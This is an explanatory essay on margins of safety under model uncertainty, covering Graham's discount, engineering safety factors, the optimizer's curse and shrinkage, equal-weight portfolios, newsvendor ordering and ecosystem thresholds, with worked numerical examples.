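# Margins of safety in decisions when the model of value may be wrong

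## What a margin of safety is and how a model can be wrong

A margin of safety is a deliberate gap between the action a decision-maker takes and the action that would be best if their estimates were exactly right. The gap leaves room for error in those estimates. An engineer who calculates that a beam must carry ten tonnes specifies one that can carry twenty, and an investor who thinks a share is worth 150 refuses to pay more than 100 for it.

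Adding a margin of safety raises a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. On the standard account, one estimates how good and how probable each action's possible outcomes are, then takes the action with the best average, weighted by probability. Someone who has done this honestly has already counted the ways things may go badly, so adding a margin seems to count the same dangers twice. Defenders of margins reply that the calculation depends on a model, a set of assumptions about what can happen, how probable it is and what it is worth, and that a model may be wrong in ways its own probabilities leave out. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of error, and a small example makes the kinds easier to distinguish.

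### A buyer with a noisy estimate

Someone can buy an asset for 100. The true values of assets like this one follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the mean, so they are worth between 80 and 120. The buyer cannot observe the true value. She has an estimate, which equals the true value plus an estimation error. The error is independent of the true value, averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 20.

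Her simplest policy is the as-if rule, which is to do whatever would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Here that means buying whenever the estimate exceeds 100. Benjamin Graham, the American investor whose books made "margin of safety" a common phrase in finance, recommended buying only when the price is well below the estimate. If "well below" means a discount of one third, the estimate must reach 150 before she pays 100, and her margin is the 50 points between the two thresholds. Half of all such assets pass the as-if rule and only about one in 26 passes Graham's, so the discount also rules out many good purchases.

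The buyer's prior is what she believes about an asset's worth before she estimates it, in this case the bell curve around 100. Her posterior is what she ought to believe after combining the prior with the estimate. Because the two standard deviations are equal, the posterior mean is halfway between the estimate and 100, and the posterior standard deviation is about 14.1. After an estimate of 110, the asset is therefore worth 105 on average, with a 36% chance that it is worth less than its price. After an estimate of 150, it is worth 125 on average, and the chance of a loss is about 4%. Statisticians call this pull toward the prior shrinkage, and it corrects for the fact that the highest estimates tend to be high partly because of chance errors.

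But halving an estimate's distance from 100 keeps it on the same side of 100, so if the estimate is above the price, the posterior mean is too. A buyer who is sure of this model and wants only the highest average profit should therefore follow the as-if rule, even though her errors are as large as the spread of true values. This depends on the price equaling the prior mean. At a price of 110, she would need an estimate of 120. Any justification for the 50-point margin must come from something other than noise of a known size.

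Average profit is a special case of a more general quantity. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give the textbook formula for the expected value of an action A:

EV(A) = Σ Pr_A(o) × V(o)

To calculate the expected utility of an action A, one multiplies the value V of each possible outcome o by the probability that A leads to it, and adds up the results. Here V measures how much the decision-maker cares about an outcome, which need not be proportional to money. Regret is the difference in value between the best available action and the chosen one, judged once the truth is known. If the buyer pays 100 for an asset she estimated at 110 and it turns out to be worth 90, her regret is 10. If she follows Graham and declines to pay 100 for an asset she estimated at 140, and it turns out to be worth 120, her regret is 20.

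### From bridges to bonds

Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, according to Hansson's *Safety Factors*, but the earliest known use of an explicit number in engineering dates from the 1860s. A safety factor is a number that multiplies or divides a calculated load or dose to leave a margin. Toxicologists adopted safety factors in the middle of the twentieth century. The numbers came from experience at least as much as from theory. The civil engineer Galambos traces them to structures that had performed well or badly, and to research on how structures behave. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) remarks that engineers calculate loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50 to 100%. Adding such a large margin to such a precise calculation is less peculiar if the margin was never meant to correct the arithmetic.

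In finance the idea grew out of lending. A company that earns five times the interest it owes can lose 80% of its earnings before its lenders are in danger, and that cushion is their margin of safety. *Notes from Security Analysis Sixth Edition Hardcover* (2016) includes a passage from Graham's textbook *Security Analysis* about investors who bought public-utility bonds in 1929 without this margin. Fixed charges consumed nearly all the net income of many of these companies, but the investors relied instead on a forecast that earnings were certain to keep rising.

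Graham wrote in his later book, *The Intelligent Investor*, that the margin's function is "rendering unnecessary an accurate estimate of the future" (reproduced in Novel Investor's *More Wisdom from The Intelligent Investor Pt 5*). A bond buyer who was sure that past earnings would continue might accept a small margin, but with a large one he need only assume that earnings will not fall far below their past level. Graham applied the same idea to shares that sell for less than their appraised value. The margin is then the difference between price and value, and it is available for "absorbing the effect of miscalculations or worse than average luck". He promised only a better chance of profit than of loss. Because the margin depends on the price, the same company may offer a large margin at one price and none at a higher one. Graham also held that a true margin is one that an investor can demonstrate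 by figures, reasoning and "a body of actual experience" (quoted in Morningstar's *Building in a margin of safety when buying shares*).

We can calculate how much a margin of safety reduces the need for accuracy. Suppose the buyer is wrong about the mean of the true values, which is actually m. The correct posterior mean is then halfway between her estimate and m. If her estimate is 110, the asset is worth its price on average only if m is at least 90, but if her estimate is 150, m can be as low as 50. In the second case she only needs to know that m is at least 50, which is much easier than knowing m accurately.

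### Four forms of margin

With P for the price and E for the estimate, a margin usually takes one of these forms.

| Form | The buyer buys when | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying factor k | E ≥ k × P | k = 1.5, so E ≥ 150 |
| Fixed buffer b | E ≥ P + b | b = 50, so E ≥ 150 |
| Cautious percentile | the 5th percentile of the posterior ≥ P | (E + 100)/2 − 1.645 × 14.1 ≥ 100, so E ≥ about 146.5 |
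| Discount d | P ≤ (1 − d) × E | d = 1/3, so E ≥ 150 |

All of them have counterparts outside finance. Clausen and Cantwell's example of a fixed buffer is the driver's rule of staying at least three seconds behind the car in front. Toxicologists take a dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by a safety factor. Structural engineers often combine two forms. They represent a load by a high value that it will rarely exceed, such as its 95th percentile, and a strength by a low value, such as its 5th percentile. They then require that S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R, where S is the load value, R is the strength value, and each γ is a safety factor of at least one.

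The factor and the discount are the same rule written two ways, since k = 1/(1 − d). The other forms give different thresholds when circumstances change. At a price of 200, a buffer of 50 requires an estimate of 250, while a one-third discount requires 300. If the buyer improves her method, so that the standard deviation of her errors falls from 20 to 10, the percentile threshold drops to about 118 while the others stay at 150. This favors percentiles if the buyer can trust her probabilities. But she computes the percentile from the model, so if the model understates the size of her estimation errors, her margin shrinks without good reason. The threshold drops to the same 118 if she wrongly believes that her errors have halved. A crude factor still leaves room for errors missing from the distribution, though it requires the same margin when none are missing.

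### Five ways of being wrong

According to Hansson, engineers use safety factors to guard against higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms and human error. He classes the first two as variability in the world and the rest as uncertainty in human knowledge. The buyer's possible errors can be sorted in a similar way.

The mildest kind of error is noise in the estimate. The buyer's model is right, but because her data are limited, she estimates that an asset worth 125 is worth 150. The model includes errors of this kind and their typical size, so the posterior can correct for them.

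Ambiguity is not knowing which of several stated probability models is right. Suppose a buyer has an estimate of 110 but does not know whether the true values average 100 or 80. The expected worth is 105 in the first case and 95 in the second. Graham (1963) gave a real example in *Securities in an Insecure World*, a lecture in San Francisco. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, then stood at about 750. His old method divided average earnings over the past ten years, about $33, by twice the interest rate on high-grade bonds, which gave a value of about 380. He had since raised this by 50%, to 570, on the ground that the government was now committed to preventing large depressions. An investor who wanted a return of 7.5% a year and expected dividends to grow by 4.5% a year could accept a dividend yield of 3%, which justified 750. If the same investor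 expected growth of 3.5%, the justified value fell to about 570.

A one-third discount protects a buyer whose estimate is up to 50% too high. The highest of these values is nearly twice the lowest, so even a discount that large would not have covered the gap between the methods Graham described.

Under misspecification, none of the models under consideration is right. For example, the true values might not follow a bell curve. Most of the assets might be worth a little over 100 and a few of them nothing, which fits neither a curve around 100 nor one around 80. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) separates this case from ambiguity and drops the assumption, often made in formal work following the statistician Abraham Wald, that the correct model is on the decision-maker's list. A buyer facing ambiguity can check a purchase against every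 model she has, and if it passes each time she is safe on average. Under misspecification, passing every check may mean little, because none of those models is right.

By Graham's account, his old method worked from 1871 to about 1954 and then stopped working. He thought that by the time a record is long enough to give confidence in a measure, new conditions have almost always made the measure undependable. His replacement was a guess, and he told his audience that the 50% figure had "no special authority behind it". Every model simplifies, so every model is misspecified to some degree. That alone cannot justify a margin, or every decision would need one. The error matters if it is large enough to turn a good choice into a bad one.

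Some errors concern outcomes that nobody listed. Suppose a buyer's model includes a range of values for an asset but not the possibility of losing it, and a new law then voids her title and leaves her with nothing. The engineering counterpart is what Hansson calls "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) counts protection against events that can't be given meaningful probabilities among the aims of good design. Atomic war is a borderline case in Graham's lecture. He named it as one of the threats facing investors but left it out of the discussion because neither he nor, he thought, anyone else had a portfolio policy for it.

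Finally, the objective may not match what the decision-maker wants. Suppose the buyer needs money she can reach in an emergency, but her model scores an asset by its worth in an ordinary year. She pays 100 for an asset that her model correctly values at 150, then cannot sell it in the year she needs the cash. A bigger discount would have locked away less of her money but would not have made the asset easier to sell.

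### Why a margin is not risk aversion

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in outcomes, and it applies even when the decision-maker knows the model is right. Someone can turn down a fair coin toss to win or lose 10 without doubting that the coin is fair. Expected utility theory represents this attitude with a utility function that rises more slowly as money increases, so losing 10 lowers utility more than gaining 10 raises it. Risk aversion can also make the buyer require an estimate above 100, and her behaviour may then look just like applying a margin of safety.

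The size of the gap is one clue to whether the buyer doubts her model. Under exponential utility, a common formula for risk aversion, uncertainty lowers the asset's worth to her by a/2 times the variance of the posterior (here 200), where a measures how much she dislikes risk. Raising her threshold to 150 takes a deduction of 25, so a must be 0.25. Someone that averse to risk would pay about 7.25 to avoid a coin toss for 10 either way. This is far beyond ordinary prudence, even for someone with her whole savings at stake, so if the buyer insists on a one-third discount, she probably has doubts about the model as well.

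Spreading the money is a better test. Suppose she divides her 100 equally among a hundred such assets, each with an estimate of 110 and with errors independent of one another. If the model is right, the standard deviation of her result falls from 14.1 to about 1.4, and risk aversion gives her hardly any reason to hold back. If the true values average 80, she loses about 5, and diversification has only made the loss more certain. Graham paired margins with diversification by analogy with insurance, arguing that the more commitments an investor makes, the more certain it becomes that total profits will exceed total losses. This holds only if the odds on each commitment are favourable. With estimates of 150 the odds would be favourable, and a hundred such purchases would gain her about 15 even if the true values averaged 80.

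## Why the option that looks best is usually overestimated

The hundred purchases above all had the same estimate, but more often a buyer appraises several assets and takes the one that looks best. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero whatever the true value, the highest estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and measured it as expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. The true value here is what an analyst would calculate with unlimited time and money.

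The proof is short. Suppose option i has a true value μ_i and an unbiased estimate V_i. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Then, as in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019),

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the estimation error of b. Which option is b doesn't depend on the estimates, so this error averages zero. The disappointment on the left therefore averages at least zero, and it averages more than zero if chance errors can raise another option's estimate above b's.

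The proof holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve, differ in size or are correlated. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, since the bidder who most overestimates the prize is likely to win it.

### How large the overestimate is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment because the true value is zero. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

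The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in the simulation made the published figures much too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
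|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The printed figures match the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, but the relevant gap is between the highest estimate and the true value of the chosen option. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, which gives a gap of 0.22. But the decision-maker fails to choose the best option 27% of the time, so the option she chooses is worth about 0.68 on average. Her average disappointment is therefore about 0.54, of which 0.32 is regret, the value lost by not always choosing the best option.

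With three equal options, the disappointment is largest but the regret is zero, because no choice could have been wrong. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a related point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the problem is an over-optimistic valuation and not necessarily a bad decision. A buyer who must take one of several options with equally noisy estimates can't do better than to pick the one with the highest estimate. The overestimate starts to cost her money when she compares that estimate with something that wasn't selected for its high estimate, such as a price or the value of doing nothing.

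The curse is smaller when the estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two options of equal value, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, and the decision-maker picks it. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. Different plans for developing one oil field, for example, might rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. An error in that estimate hardly affects which plan looks best, though every plan could still lose money if the estimate is too high.

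### Shrinking each estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage. In the running example it moves an estimate of 140 halfway back to the prior mean of 100, to 120. The fraction of the distance that remains is the share of the variance in the buyer's estimates that comes from real differences between assets. With m for the mean of the true values, τ for their standard deviation and σ for the standard deviation of the error, the general formula for normal distributions is:

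posterior mean = m + w × (E − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If she appraises ten such assets, the highest estimate averages about 144, but the asset with that estimate is worth only about 122 on average. At a price of 100, she would expect an average profit of about 44 if she took the estimate at face value, but about 22, the correct figure, if she shrank it first.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why this works. The posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates, and the buyer knows the estimates when she chooses. The true value of whichever option she picks based on them will therefore equal its posterior mean on average, so her expected disappointment is zero. The option with the highest posterior mean is also, by definition, worth at least as much on average as the option with the highest raw estimate.

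The correction to an estimate of 140 is 20 points whether the buyer looked at one asset or a hundred. Looking at more assets makes the winning estimate higher, and the formula takes more off a higher estimate, so she needs no separate adjustment for the number of assets. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains when this holds. Shrinkage is enough if a company tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well. If it tests a single change many times and counts only the successful tests, it must also model the selection.

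### What shrinkage implies for the margin

The buyer should pay a price P when the posterior mean is at least P. Solving the formula for the estimate gives the margin that noise alone can justify:

E − P = (σ² / τ²) × (P − m)

In the example the two variances are equal, so the margin is the price minus 100. This gives the margins already found, zero at a price of 100 and 10 at a price of 110. At a price of 90 the margin is −10, so an estimate of 80 is enough. Assets of this type are worth 100 on average, and a noisy estimate of 80 is only weak evidence that this one is worth less, so its posterior mean is 90. Graham's one-third discount would require an estimate of 135 at the same price.

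The usual argument for a margin is that estimates are noisy and the best-looking ones are too high. This supports a margin only when the price is above what such assets are typically worth. The margin can then be large: if the buyer's errors had a standard deviation of 40 instead of 20, she would need an estimate of 150 to justify paying 110. The calculation also assumes that the price carries no information. If sellers know more than she does, an asset offered at 90 may not be typical, and her prior for it should be lower than 100.

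Unequal noise can change which asset she should buy. Suppose one asset has an estimate of 150 with an error of 20, and another has an estimate of 135 with an error of 10. The weight w is 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The first estimate shrinks to 125 and the second to 128, so the asset with the lower original estimate is the better purchase. A flat discount of one third reduces the estimates to 100 and 90, which keeps the original order. A fixed buffer also keeps it, because neither rule accounts for how reliable each estimate is.

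A reader's comment on Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives a similar example with ten boxes of coins. The label on each box shows the number of coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls. One box is marked 50, and its dice have only one side, so the label is exact. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their dice have twenty sides and their labels range from 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than someone who takes the box marked 50.

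### Where the prior comes from

All of this assumes the buyer knows the distribution of true values. The solution, which Muehlhauser called "rather straightforward", is to assign a prior to the true values, calculate the posterior means and rank the options by those.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case for shrinkage in its 2011 article *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, though with more doubts about the arithmetic. He criticized the approach of a donor who makes a very rough estimate of the good a charity does per dollar, cuts it by 75% in case of waste or failure, and concludes that what remains is still excellent. Suppose the donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. Cutting the estimate by 75% leaves 2.5 however rough it is. Shrinking it toward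 the prior leaves 5 if the error has a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.1 if the standard deviation is 10.

Karnofsky extended this to the case where the standard deviation of the error is always as large as the estimate X. The posterior mean is then X/(X² + 1), which falls as the claim grows once X exceeds 1. A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. He used this to answer Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. His answer depends heavily on the assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the standard deviation stayed at 1, a claim of 100 would shrink only to 50.

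Karnofsky also gave an example where the prior is easy to find. The rating site BeerAdvocate in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at 3.66, the average for the whole site. By that formula, three five-star reviews yield a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 yield 4.70. But the site gave no formal reason for using ten extra reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed that it had once used a higher number, and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically. He could not say what the right average was for a charity that treats intestinal worms. It might be the average for deworming charities, for health charities or for all charities, and nobody had figures for any of them. He concluded that donors need to make the adjustment but can rarely do it well with an explicit formula, and he relied on intuition instead.

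A former GiveWell analyst criticized both versions in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). A wrong-way reduction, a term from David Chapman, is a supposedly simple solution that turns out to be harder than the original problem, often because it needs something we don't have. Here we lack a record of past estimates alongside accurately measured results. The analyst accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organization that has one, but most philanthropic programs have never been rigorously evaluated, and many causes are too new to have any record.

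Coverage Critic also rejects the usual substitutes. One is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Suppose a vitamin supplement works well at one dose, and a charity wants to hand out three times as much. Assigning equal chances to the benefit more than tripling and less than tripling would hide the fact that nobody knows, when it would be more sensible to ask an expert. The other substitute is Karnofsky's intuition. Coverage Critic argues that if Karnofsky really had a prior in his head, he could draw it and do the calculation, so his method is closer to ordinary critical thinking than to Bayesian statistics. The post recommends evaluating a choice with several models and funding projects that soon produce observable results.

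A wrong prior can lead the buyer to make bad purchases or miss good ones. Suppose she believes that true values have a standard deviation of 20, but it is really 10. At a price of 110, she buys whenever the estimate reaches 120. Her purchases then have an average estimate of about 132. She expects them to be worth about 116 on average, but they are really worth about 106, so she loses almost 4 on each purchase instead of gaining 6. She should have waited for an estimate of 150. If she instead believes the standard deviation is 10 when it is really 20, she waits for 150 when 120 would be enough, and misses good purchases. At a price of 100, neither mistake affects what she buys, because the correct threshold is 100 whatever the standard deviation.

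*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that the first mistake is more common, since people who know little tend to use priors that are too wide. Some of the curse then survives the correction. The essay also observes that as a prior becomes flatter, ranking options by posterior mean becomes the same as ranking them by raw estimate. This weakens the objection somewhat, because a buyer who refuses to use a prior and takes her estimates literally is acting as if an asset could be worth almost anything, even though nearly all the assets are worth between 60 and 140.

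She may not need an exact prior either. The more reliable 135 is a better choice than the noisy 150 as long as true values average 100 and their standard deviation is below about 24.5. If she is confident of both conditions, it doesn't matter whether the standard deviation is 12 or 20. This check helps when the plausible priors are fairly close together. Coverage Critic mostly discusses cases where they are not, such as the chance of some future technology, where the analyst's own guesses ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The objection seems right in those cases, because the formula can show that some skepticism is justified, but any particular amount of shrinkage is close to a guess.

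### Methods that rely less on the prior

A buyer can avoid selection bias without a prior by making two independent estimates of each option, choosing with the first and valuing the chosen option with the second. Selection can't inflate the second estimate, because that estimate played no part in the choice. But each decision uses only part of the data, so the buyer chooses less accurately. Gelman mentions another method, the parametric bootstrap, from a 2007 paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. It uses simulated data to estimate the bias and then subtracts it.

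A different approach is to keep the prior but make the results less sensitive to it. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, start from ordinary shrinkage with a single prior for all experiments, which they call global shrinkage. They then let each experiment's own result widen its prior. Instead of a fixed variance τ², their method uses

((E − m)² + τ²) / 4

The further an estimate lies from the prior mean, the less the method shrinks it proportionally. With the buyer's numbers, an estimate of 110 shrinks to about 102 instead of 105, while an estimate of 200 shrinks only to about 187 instead of 150. The correction never exceeds 18 points and disappears for very extreme estimates. This is sensible if a few assets really are exceptional, but if the extreme estimates come from extreme errors, the buyer gets too little correction where she needs it most.

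Their simulations show a similar trade-off. When the prior is right, global shrinkage performs best of the methods they compare. As the prior mean moves away from the truth, or as exceptional effects become more common, the new method starts to perform better. With enough exceptional effects, global shrinkage does worse than taking results at face value. In a third test, where the simulated company also selects on a second measure that the analysis ignores, the new method has less bias but global shrinkage has lower mean squared error.

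They also used 167 real experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples. The average gap between the first estimate and the repeat, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 at face value, 1.121 with global shrinkage and 1.012 with the new method, reductions of about 12% and 21%. The researchers were testing their own method on their employer's data, and the repeats are noisy too. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that 90% intervals around the face-value estimates contained the repeat result 92% of the time, so in this sample the new method improved the estimates but not the intervals. Meta also has a long record of past experiments from which to estimate a prior, and even Coverage Critic expects shrinkage to work in that situation.

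Some statisticians choose the amount of shrinkage that minimizes worst-case regret, without assigning probabilities to the true values. *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (2022) takes this approach. The researcher must still specify how wide a range of values is possible, and the paper considers what happens if that range is wrong. If the range is wide enough, the shrinkage disappears, much as it does with a flat prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares existing corrections and finds that the right one depends on the size of the effects and the decision-maker's goal. A method that accurately estimates the winner's value is not always the best one for picking the winner.

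None of these methods helps much if the model is wrong about the options it recommends. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on past data, the past treatments were random, and the decision-maker sets aside separate data for checking. But the model is badly wrong about the treatment it recommends. In one version, the best treatment is worth 100, while the model predicts 90 for the recommended treatment, which actually yields nothing. The model can be accurate on average because treatments like the recommended one make up little of the past data, but optimization then selects them. More data of the same kind would not remove this error, because it comes from misspecification and not from noise.

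### Equal weighting against optimized portfolios

Investors have studied a similar problem with real data. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz introduced mean-variance optimization, a method for choosing the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and variance. It requires estimates of each asset's average return and variance, and its covariance with every other asset, which add up to 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The method gives more weight to assets with high estimated returns, and some of those estimates are high by luck.

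DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this method with the 1/N rule, which divides the money equally among N assets and needs no estimates. They tested 14 models (the standard version and extensions designed to reduce estimation error) on seven datasets, and judged each model on returns not used in its estimates. They measured the Sharpe ratio (the average return above a safe rate, divided by its standard deviation), the certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio), and turnover (the amount of trading the strategy requires). None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures.

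Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also estimated that the standard optimization method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who took this to mean that investors could switch to optimization in the year 2500, if the same stocks were still around. Collins warns that the academic record is "messier" than that.

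Much of the trouble is that average returns are very hard to estimate. If an asset's annual return has a standard deviation of 20%, ten years of data give its average return with a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points, roughly as large as the average itself is likely to be. Monthly data from the same ten years give the standard deviation to within about 1.3 points. This suggests using only the reliable estimates, as several later papers do. Curran and Zalla (2020), in *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?*, consider strategies that use only variances and covariances. They also describe the difference that DeMiguel and colleagues found between optimized and equally weighted portfolios as statistically insignificant, so the original result is better evidence that optimization gained nothing than that it did harm.

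*Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) also drops the relationships between assets. Using data from 1926 to 2012, it argues that simple models based on each asset's own volatility probably strike a good balance between using information and avoiding error. In another reply, the finance researcher Bowei Li suggests that the original comparison may have sample selection bias.

Equal weighting is an extreme form of shrinkage. An investor who shrank every asset's estimates all the way to a common average would have no reason to hold more of one asset than another. Equal weighting's performance against 14 optimized alternatives is good evidence that estimation error can cancel all the gains from optimization. But its protection differs from Graham's, because an equal-weight investor stays fully invested whatever the market price.

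## When an error on one side costs more than an error on the other

A decision-maker should sometimes aim above or below her best estimate, even after shrinkage has made it as good as her evidence allows. A shopkeeper loses sales if she orders too little stock and has to dispose of the leftovers if she orders too much. If the lost sales cost more, she should order more than she expects to sell, even if her forecast is unbiased. This reason for a margin applies even when the model is not in doubt, though the right size of the margin still depends on the model.

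### Aiming at a percentile

Operations researchers call the shopkeeper's choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, give the standard solution, which follows from asking what one more unit would do. If demand turns out to be higher than the order, the extra unit avoids the cost of a unit short, U. If not, it adds the cost of a unit left over, O. With F(q) for the probability that demand is no higher than the order q, the seller should keep adding units until the two effects balance:

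(1 − F(q)) × U = F(q) × O, so F(q) = U / (U + O)

If a unit of shortfall costs nine times as much as a unit of excess, the right-hand side is 0.9, and she should order the 90th percentile of demand. If demand follows a bell curve, that is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, each unit short costs 9, and each unit left over costs 1. A buyer who follows the as-if rule orders 100, and her errors cost about 80 on average. If she orders 126, they cost about 35. The margin of 26 units cuts the average cost of error by more than half, even though her forecast is unbiased.

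The same rule can also produce a margin in the other direction. If each leftover costs nine times as much as each lost sale, she should order the 10th percentile of demand, which is about 74. Caution here means moving away from the more expensive mistake, so the safer order is sometimes the smaller one.

The calculation also depends on her estimate of the spread of demand, which may be wrong. Suppose the true standard deviation is 40 but she believes it is 20. Her order of 126 is then 0.64 standard deviations above the mean and covers demand about 74% of the time instead of 90%. Her average cost rises to about 89, when an order of 151 would have kept it to 70. The opposite mistake is about as expensive. If she believes the standard deviation is 40 and it is really 20, she orders 151 and pays about 52 on average instead of 35.

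The seller can include this doubt in the calculation if she can list the possible spreads. When standard deviations of 20 and 40 seem equally likely, the 90th percentile of the combined distribution is about 138, close to halfway between the orders she would place for each alone. The doubt changes the margin but doesn't require a new rule. A spread she never considered is harder to allow for, and the danger grows as the costs become more unequal. If a shortfall costs 999 times as much as an excess, the rule puts the order at the 99.9th percentile, 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If the true spread is twice what she assumed, her chance of falling short is then about 6% instead of 0.1%, or about sixty times as high. With costs of nine to one, the same mistake raises the chance from 10% to 26%. Very unequal costs therefore make her depend on the far tail of her model, where she has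 the least data.

The buyer in the earlier sections decides whether to buy, not how much, so she has to compare her average gain with her average loss. When the price was 100 and true values averaged 100, noise alone justified no margin. But if she has borrowed the money, and each point of loss hurts her as much as nine points of gain would help, she should buy only if her estimate is at least about 124. To justify Graham's threshold of 150, a point of loss would have to matter more than a hundred times as much as a point of gain. Unequal losses can therefore explain a substantial part of his discount, but hardly all of it.

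### A cliff at an uncertain distance

In the newsvendor problem the cost of a shortfall grows one unit at a time. Some losses come all at once, as when a beam breaks or a fish stock collapses. Suppose a decision-maker chooses a target x and receives a payoff of x, but a normal error with a mean of zero is added to the target, and she loses everything if the total exceeds 100. With σ for the standard deviation of the error and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, her average payoff is

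x × Φ((100 − x) / σ)

Aiming below 100 gives up some payoff for certain but makes her more likely to keep the rest. If she aims exactly at 100, she goes over half the time and averages 50, whatever σ is. The table shows the best she can do.

| Standard deviation of the error | Best margin below 100 | Chance of going over | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 6% | 79 |
| 20 | 22 | 14% | 67 |
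| 30 | 23 | 23% | 60 |
| 40 | 20 | 30% | 55 |
| 80 | 0 | 50% | 50 |

As the error gets larger, the best margin first grows and then shrinks to zero. When the error is small, aiming slightly short of the edge removes most of the danger. When it is very large, the same margin barely changes her chance of going over, so she gives up payoff for little extra safety. With a standard deviation of 100, she should even aim past the edge, at about 113, because she will go over more than half the time anyway and aiming higher increases her payoff when she doesn't.

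Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found the same rise and fall in a more realistic setting. An earlier version, *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management* (2007), sets out the mathematics. A manager decides each year how much pollution to allow into an ecosystem such as a lake. Pollution brings economic benefits, but the damage rises with the square of the amount that has built up. Each year a fixed share of the accumulated pollution carries over and a random amount arrives from nature. If the total passes a threshold, the ecosystem releases a further dose, such as phosphorus from a lake's sediment. A lake that has crossed the threshold can recover once pollution falls far enough.

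The two economists compare the pollution expected next year with the target the manager would set if she knew for certain which side of the threshold the lake would be on. The difference between the two is her precaution. In the simplest version of their result,

precaution = ½ × h × (Bkr + 2Tr + r²)

Here B is the share of pollution that carries over, k is the benefit of releasing one more unit, r is the extra dose and T is the threshold. The important term is h, which measures how much one more unit of pollution raises the chance of crossing the threshold. It is the height of the bell curve of natural variation at the point where that variation would just tip the lake.

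This explains the rise and fall. If the planned total stays 20 units below the threshold and natural variation has a standard deviation of 5, a crossing would take a shock four standard deviations from the mean, so h is practically zero. With a standard deviation of 20, h is about 0.012. With 80, the curve is so spread out that h drops to about 0.005. Precaution is valuable when the manager's actions change the odds of a crossing, and they change those odds less when uncertainty is very small or very large. Brozovic and Schlenker found that uncertainty about where the threshold lies can have the same effect as natural variation.

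They use this to explain a familiar disagreement between regulators. One wants to cut pollution now and relax the limits once scientists know more, while another wants to put off costly cuts until scientists know more. The two can agree about the economics and how the lake works but still disagree about what to do because they started with different degrees of uncertainty.

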